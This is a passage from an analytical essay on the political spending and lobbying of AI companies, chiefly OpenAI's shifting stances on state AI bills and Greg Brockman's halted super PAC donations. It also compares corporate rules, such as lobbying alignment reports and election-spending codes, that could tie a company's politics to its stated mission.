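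OpenAI's support for independent audits was a larger step than its praise for SB 53, because audits could cost the company money and expose its mistakes. Curi reports that OpenAI backed an auditing bill in California "at the 11th hour". In September, Lehane told reporters that the company supported two bipartisan bills that would force AI labs to accept independent audits. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which required such audits. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor would pay to avoid them.

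However, a company that backs a bill when it is close to passing gets some credit without having helped much, and may get a hearing on the final wording. People close to the companies told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and concentrate on shaping it in their favour. Judging OpenAI's support in California would require knowing what changes it asked for beforehand.

The changes may have hurt OpenAI in Washington. According to Curi's unnamed sources, policymakers are frustrated that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another.

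### Why did Brockman and OpenAI change course?

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI away from opposing regulation and candidates who supported it. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Public hostility to AI and Brockman's unease about the super PAC could also explain some of the change. Each explanation implies a different order of events.

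| Explanation | What one would expect | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pressure | Changes soon after complaints, on the subjects staff raised | The June 1 statement, Brockman's message and the switch in Illinois | Support for audits, which came months later |
| Brockman's own unease | He holds back money when he chooses; OpenAI's positions on bills stay the same | The payment that did not arrive by March; his doubts about the group's spending | OpenAI's changes on bills |
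| Public backlash | Visible gestures, more of them as the election approaches | The June 1 statement; support for audits in September | Brockman's silence outside the company |
| Advancing capabilities | Stricter positions after new models or accidents | Support for audits after the July break-in at Hugging Face | The changes in June; Brockman's gift, which is not a company position |

Staff pressure best explains the June 1 statement. Employees had asked OpenAI in May to clarify the relationship, the company did so soon afterwards, and Kwon showed them the post. OpenAI also had a public image to protect, but no outside event in late May explains the statement's timing as well as the meeting does.

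Brockman's decision is harder to attribute. His second gift was already overdue by the end of March, two months before the May meeting, so the meeting cannot explain the delay. The February complaints came early enough to have influenced him, but he may already have had doubts of his own. In a May interview he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He most likely had the campaign against Bores in mind, since it was by far the group's most prominent. He may also have missed the payment for reasons unrelated to politics, and neither the Brockmans nor the super PAC would comment when the *Times* asked about it.

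Brockman told only his colleagues, and this is better evidence of the staff's influence than the date. If he had mainly wanted to improve his public reputation, he would have gained more by telling the public, especially in a month when the Bores race was drawing national coverage. He also talked about the effect on his colleagues. In the lines the *Times* quoted, he regrets the distraction but does not say it was his reason for stopping. The staff therefore probably helped turn a delayed payment into a decision to stop, but Lovely's headline that employees "forced" him to back down goes further than Brockman's own words.

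Managers' fear of losing researchers may have given employees more influence, since the best researchers could easily find work elsewhere. No employee is publicly known to have threatened to resign over Leading the Future, but managers can worry about departures even if no one threatens to leave.

Public hostility grew steadily through the year, mostly over data centres and jobs, so it is hard to match to any one decision. Its clearest signs came too late to explain why the Brockmans stopped funding Leading the Future in June. More than 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed a letter urging their party's leaders to refuse the group's money, but not until September. Backlash better explains OpenAI's support for audits that month. The July break-in at Hugging Face had also given both the public and OpenAI's engineers a reason to want outside checks.

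OpenAI's own explanation accounts for the audits better than for anything else the company did in 2026. It is also the hardest explanation to test, because OpenAI sees its models' abilities months before outsiders can. But those abilities had been growing for years while OpenAI asked for a moratorium on state laws and then for a liability shield. The company went from supporting the shield to supporting SB 315 within a few weeks in spring, the same weeks in which staff objections arose. Its models' abilities could hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the switch.

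### The midterms and after

The money the Brockmans withheld made little visible difference to the elections. On June 23, twelve days after Brockman's message, Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future's network spent more than $8.1 million against him, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was a poor test of what voters thought about regulation.

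The two main AI networks spent about two fifths of their primary money on that one primary, according to figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become.

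*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) reports that Altman conceded in early October that the industry's election spending had not worked. His remark was about results, so it does not show that he accepted the employees' objection, which would have meant not wanting the spending to succeed. An executive who stops paying for a campaign because it fails may pay for a better one.

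The November results were no better for the industry. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the Republicans either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

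Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, also did badly in close contests. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC of this kind gets much of its power from legislators' fear of being its next target, so these defeats may protect the sponsors of future AI bills more than the loss of one donor would.

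Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, so a further $25 million from the Brockmans might have gone unspent. The employees' complaints may therefore have changed how OpenAI's president used his money without affecting any race.

OpenAI is also finding other ways to take part in politics. Yildirim reported that it is one of several backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to work with local politicians from 2027 on standards for data centres and to prevent bans on building them. In June OpenAI had promised to argue its case in its own name and to be open about any change in its approach to political giving. Its staff could ask it to publish how much it pays the new group and which campaigns the money supports.

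Employees may be more cautious about asking than they were in May. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees the day after Brockman's reversal became public. Their cases did not concern lobbying, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Brockman had said only that he had no plans to give more "at this time", and OpenAI's June statement leaves him free to resume giving before the next election.

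## What rules could tie a company's politics to its stated mission?

Greg Brockman stopped giving to Leading the Future by his own choice, not because of a company rule. Investors and campaigners have spent years devising rules for corporate politics in other industries, especially oil. Most of these rules make a company disclose or review its political activity, and few forbid any of it.

| Rule | Company lobbying | Company election spending | Trade associations | Executives' own donations |
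|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying alignment report | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Model code for election spending | No | Yes | Yes, if they spend on elections | No |
| Review of association memberships | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the three would have covered the Brockmans' $25 million.

### Comparing lobbying with stated goals

In a lobbying alignment report, a company compares its lobbying with its stated goals, identifies conflicts and explains what it will do about them. Investors demanded such reports from oil companies because many of the companies had endorsed the Paris climate agreement while they or their trade associations opposed climate laws. In May 2020, a proposal for such a report won 53% of the vote at Chevron's annual meeting, against the board's advice. A similar proposal at ExxonMobil won 64% a year later.

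The votes were not binding, but both companies later published reports. Their disclosures changed, but it is harder to show that their lobbying did. A company usually writes its own report and decides what counts as a conflict, so investors also need outside assessments such as InfluenceMap's.

A useful report from an AI lab would list each important bill, the changes the lab requested and its reasons. Federal lobbying reports may name the bills, but they leave out the requests and the reasons. OpenAI could check its requests against its June 2026 policy agenda. The agenda is specific enough to conflict with a particular amendment, so it would be a much stricter test than the company's mission of benefiting humanity.

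Reviews of trade associations have produced clearer changes in conduct. Shell examined 19 associations in 2019 and left one, a group of American refiners, after finding a serious conflict over climate policy. BP left three associations the following year. In January 2021 the French company Total left the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main US lobby group, and two months later API endorsed putting a price on carbon. Total's departure may have helped, but President Biden had also taken office that January and API had reason to expect stricter climate rules.

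Shell and BP stayed in the American Petroleum Institute (API), arguing that they could influence it from inside. They faced the choice Hirschman described between voice, which means trying to change an organization as a member, and exit, which means leaving it. When a company leaves, the association loses dues and some credibility, but it also loses a member that might have argued for a different position.

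Microsoft would be an obvious candidate for such a review because it stayed silent on SB 1047 while TechNet lobbied against the bill. A published review would have required Microsoft to say whether it agreed with TechNet and, if not, what it had done about the disagreement.

### The model code for election spending

The Center for Political Accountability, an American nonprofit, wrote a model code for companies that spend money on elections. It released the code in 2020 and now calls it a framework. The current text, in the Center for Political Accountability's *CPA-Zicklin Framework for Corporate Political Spending* (2026), has 12 provisions. A company that follows it must, among other things:

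- get written approval from a senior officer before any political spending;
- disclose its direct contributions, and its payments to trade associations and other tax-exempt groups that use them for politics;
- obtain reports from those groups on how they use the money and which candidates it promotes;
- review every year whether the candidates and groups it funds hold positions that conflict with its core values.

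The board or an independent committee supervises all this. The board must also consider the spending's wider social and economic effects, separately from the review of values.

The code would cover both Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action and Meta's payments to its own super PACs. Meta's directors, for example, would have to ask whether the candidates its super PACs support hold positions that conflict with the company's safety framework. They might well conclude that none do, since the framework contains nothing about legislation.

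The code does not cover lobbying, so OpenAI could have followed it fully while asking for a veto of SB 1047. It covers money from the company's treasury but not from a political action committee funded by employees, according to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog. Executives may also spend their own money, provided that the company does not reimburse them. One provision requires political spending to reflect the company's interests and not those of individual officers. That would stop an executive from using company money for a personal cause, but not from making a personal donation that helps the company.

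According to the Center for Political Accountability, a company can gain recognition for following the code if its board adopts it or if the company states that its existing policies are consistent with it. The second option makes symbolic compliance easy, and little evidence shows that adopting the code changes where the money goes. The donation pauses after January 6, 2021, suggest that a more specific rule might work better, because companies that promised not to fund the election objectors mostly held back for longer than those that paused all giving.

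A company can also ban the use of its treasury money on elections. The Erb Institute at the University of Michigan, which publishes principles for corporate political responsibility, accepts a public ban as an alternative to the model code. Outsiders could more easily check whether a company was following the ban on donations to super PACs than on donations to 501(c)(4) groups.

### What shareholders have asked for

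Shareholders of a public company can propose that it adopt rules like these. In 2021 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal asking the board to report on whether the company's direct and indirect lobbying aligned with its policies on artificial intelligence, among other subjects. The proposal won 38.04% of the vote, according to *Lobbying activities at Microsoft*, a page from PRI, a network of large investors. Microsoft opposed it and pointed to its existing disclosures, including an annual report on its political action committee (RTTNews, 2021).

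Support at Alphabet and Meta has been lower, mainly because their founders hold shares with ten votes each. In June 2025, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal that Brewin Dolphin, a British wealth manager, lists as a report on aligning lobbying with child safety policies. It received about 5% of the vote, with 655 million votes for and 11.8 billion against, according to TechGraph.

These percentages don't show what other investors thought. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates their view by assuming that every ten-vote share was voted as the board wanted and removing those votes. Those shares carried 8.36 billion votes in 2026. Subtracting the same number from the 2025 result would raise support for the child safety proposal to about 16%, still a clear defeat. At Meta, an earlier proposal for a yearly report on lobbying won 20.6%, according to PRI's *Lobbying Expenditures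 Disclosure at FACEBOOK, INC*. If Mark Zuckerberg controlled about the same share of the vote then as now, roughly half of the remaining votes supported it.

Lobbying has since dropped off the ballots:

| Company | Latest annual meeting | Shareholder proposals | On lobbying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | June 2026 | 10 | None | All failed; the strongest, for one vote per share, won 31.1% |
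| Meta | May 2026 | 10 | None known | All failed |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | 6 | None | All failed; two on human rights won more than a quarter of the vote |

The results for Meta come from Barchart and those for Microsoft from GeekWire. Microsoft's next meeting is on December 8, 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* page.

Investors have also become less willing to support shareholder proposals about AI. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks investors prefer to leave the details of AI oversight to boards.

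Companies can also keep proposals off the ballot more easily than before. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, used to give its opinion when a company wanted to exclude a proposal, but it stopped reviewing most such requests for the 2026 season. Four of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Microsoft left a proposal for an independent chairman off its 2025 ballot without the SEC's opinion, according to Manifest.

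A failed proposal can still have some effect, but the effect is hard to prove. A 2026 proposal at Alphabet asked the company to make its audit committee responsible for AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to act before the vote, because Alphabet had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Alphabet could have had other reasons for creating that committee.

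OpenAI and Anthropic are still private, so the public can't file shareholder proposals at either company. If Anthropic goes public as planned, employees who own stock may be able to file one on lobbying, as Amazon employees did on climate.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that is supposed to protect the mission and that can choose the company's directors.

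| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Power over directors | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Can elect a majority of the board |
| Power over safety | Its safety committee can stop the release of a model | No published veto over releases |
| Power over lobbying | None stated | None stated |
| Power over executives' personal donations | None stated | None stated |

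Either body could still influence political conduct through its choice of directors. A board that answers to the Foundation could require OpenAI to publish the changes it requests to bills. The Trust could choose directors who want Anthropic to follow the model code. But replacing a director over one donation would be drastic, and neither body is publicly known to have used its powers to influence political conduct.

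OpenAI's directors might have a more direct duty, because a condition of its restructuring requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Deciding whether to oppose a bill that requires safety tests seems to be at least partly a safety issue. If so, the directors could not lawfully oppose the bill to save investors money, though they could oppose it because they thought the tests were bad. OpenAI could reply that the condition covers its own models and not its views on legislation. Neither the company nor the two attorneys general who negotiated the condition have publicly settled whether it covers both.

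The Foundation may also be too close to the company to supervise it strictly. When the new structure took effect, their boards had nearly the same members, including Altman. Anthropic's trustees are more independent because they have no financial stake in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

### Rules that companies follow without effect

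A lab could follow every rule above and still lobby against its mission. Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied why some companies' social programmes reach their goals and others don't. They compared four anonymised multinationals under similar outside pressure, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 documents. For 13 programmes, they could tell whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought the goal had been met. Where the two disagreed, they gave more weight to the beneficiaries.

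| Company | Approach | Programmes that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| SouthMining and WaterCo | Local managers studied the effects and changed the programme | 5 of 7 |
| NorthMining and TobaCo | Headquarters set common standards and checked compliance | 1 of 6 |

NorthMining, for instance, partnered with local authorities so that a mine would benefit the people living near it. The authorities were corrupt, and most of the money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company's head of legal affairs told the researchers that it had "obeyed all the laws" and "paid all the taxes". NorthMining had carried out its policy, but it did not know enough about the region to see that the policy was failing.

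At the less successful companies, managers valued social programmes mostly for reducing risks to the business, and collected the information headquarters needed to reassure shareholders and the media. At the other two, managers were more confident that the programmes would eventually be worthwhile, so they felt less pressure to prove it and had more room to find out what worked.

For a lab, this suggests asking safety researchers what an amendment would do before lobbyists propose it, and checking afterwards whether the law caught the failures it was meant to catch. An annual report written by the policy team alone would be closer to NorthMining's approach. The lesson is tentative because the researchers studied only four companies and could not fully rule out differences in outside pressure. The companies also apparently wanted their programmes to succeed, whereas a lab that opposes a law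 because of its cost may already understand the law's effects.

Outsiders would have trouble telling the two approaches apart, because they can check whether a company applies the same standards everywhere but can't easily check whether its staff learn from failures. Athanasopoulou and colleagues recommend asking who has the authority to change a practice and what the company learned when one failed.

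A rule that nobody takes seriously may do more harm than no rule. In *The Dangers of Decoupling*, MacLean and Behnam (2010) studied a large financial services firm where deceptive selling was widespread and the compliance programme was disconnected from the core business. They argue that the programme made the firm look legitimate and so helped the misconduct become routine, until the firm lost its good standing with outsiders.

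*When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, by MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, then examined 182 professionals in finance and the drug industry. Where companies had adopted ethics programmes without putting them into practice, staff tended to see the programmes as less legitimate and were more cynical about their employer, and unethical behaviour was more common. These findings are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the case study for how one of these problems leads to another.

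Staff may dismiss such rules if they see them as unfair. In *The (Il)legitimacy of Compliance?*, the law professor Donald Langevoort discusses Wells Fargo, the bank whose employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. He suggests that staff see compliance messages as unfair when managers ignore the conflict between those messages and sales targets. A lobbyist whose bonus depends on stopping expensive bills would probably see an alignment review the same way, so the lab would have to change how it judges lobbyists as well as what it asks them to report.

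### Promising less, and the right to give

A company that expects people to compare its lobbying with its promises has a reason to promise less. In Desai's research on policing, agencies under competing pressures were similarly less likely to write down what they did. A company can also weaken a goal it has already set. In 2020 BP planned to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced that target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. Its lobbying review probably had little to do with these changes, but each one made lobbying for more oil easier to reconcile with the company's plans.

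An AI lab could satisfy a rule requiring consistency with its promises by weakening them, for example by replacing a promise to support strong safety laws with a promise to take part in public debate. Disclosure rules are less vulnerable to this. If a lab has to publish the amendments it proposes, critics can judge them against any standard they choose, including promises the lab has since withdrawn. A lab might object that publishing them would make legislators less willing to negotiate with it, which is a reason to publish them after the vote.

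Executives and staff also have political rights. OpenAI probably could not forbid Brockman to donate, because California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. The same law protects the researchers who gave money to Leading the Future's opponents, and a ban covering both sides would have deprived the critics of one of their few ways to act.

Finance has a narrower precedent. A 2010 SEC rule generally bars an investment firm from charging a public pension fund for two years after one of the firm's senior people gives more than a small amount to an official who influences the fund's choice of managers. Many firms therefore require staff to get permission before making political donations. But the rule is meant to prevent bribery, and a lab that required permission only to protect its reputation would have a weaker case, particularly in California.

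A lab could instead ask its top executives to tell the board about large political gifts, and could bar its policy staff from advising the groups that receive them. At OpenAI, these rules would have brought the Brockmans' gift to the board's attention and kept Lehane from helping to plan the super PAC. At Anthropic, the disclosure rule would cover Amodei's $1 million donation. It need not apply to research engineers, because nobody is likely to mistake their gifts for the company's position.
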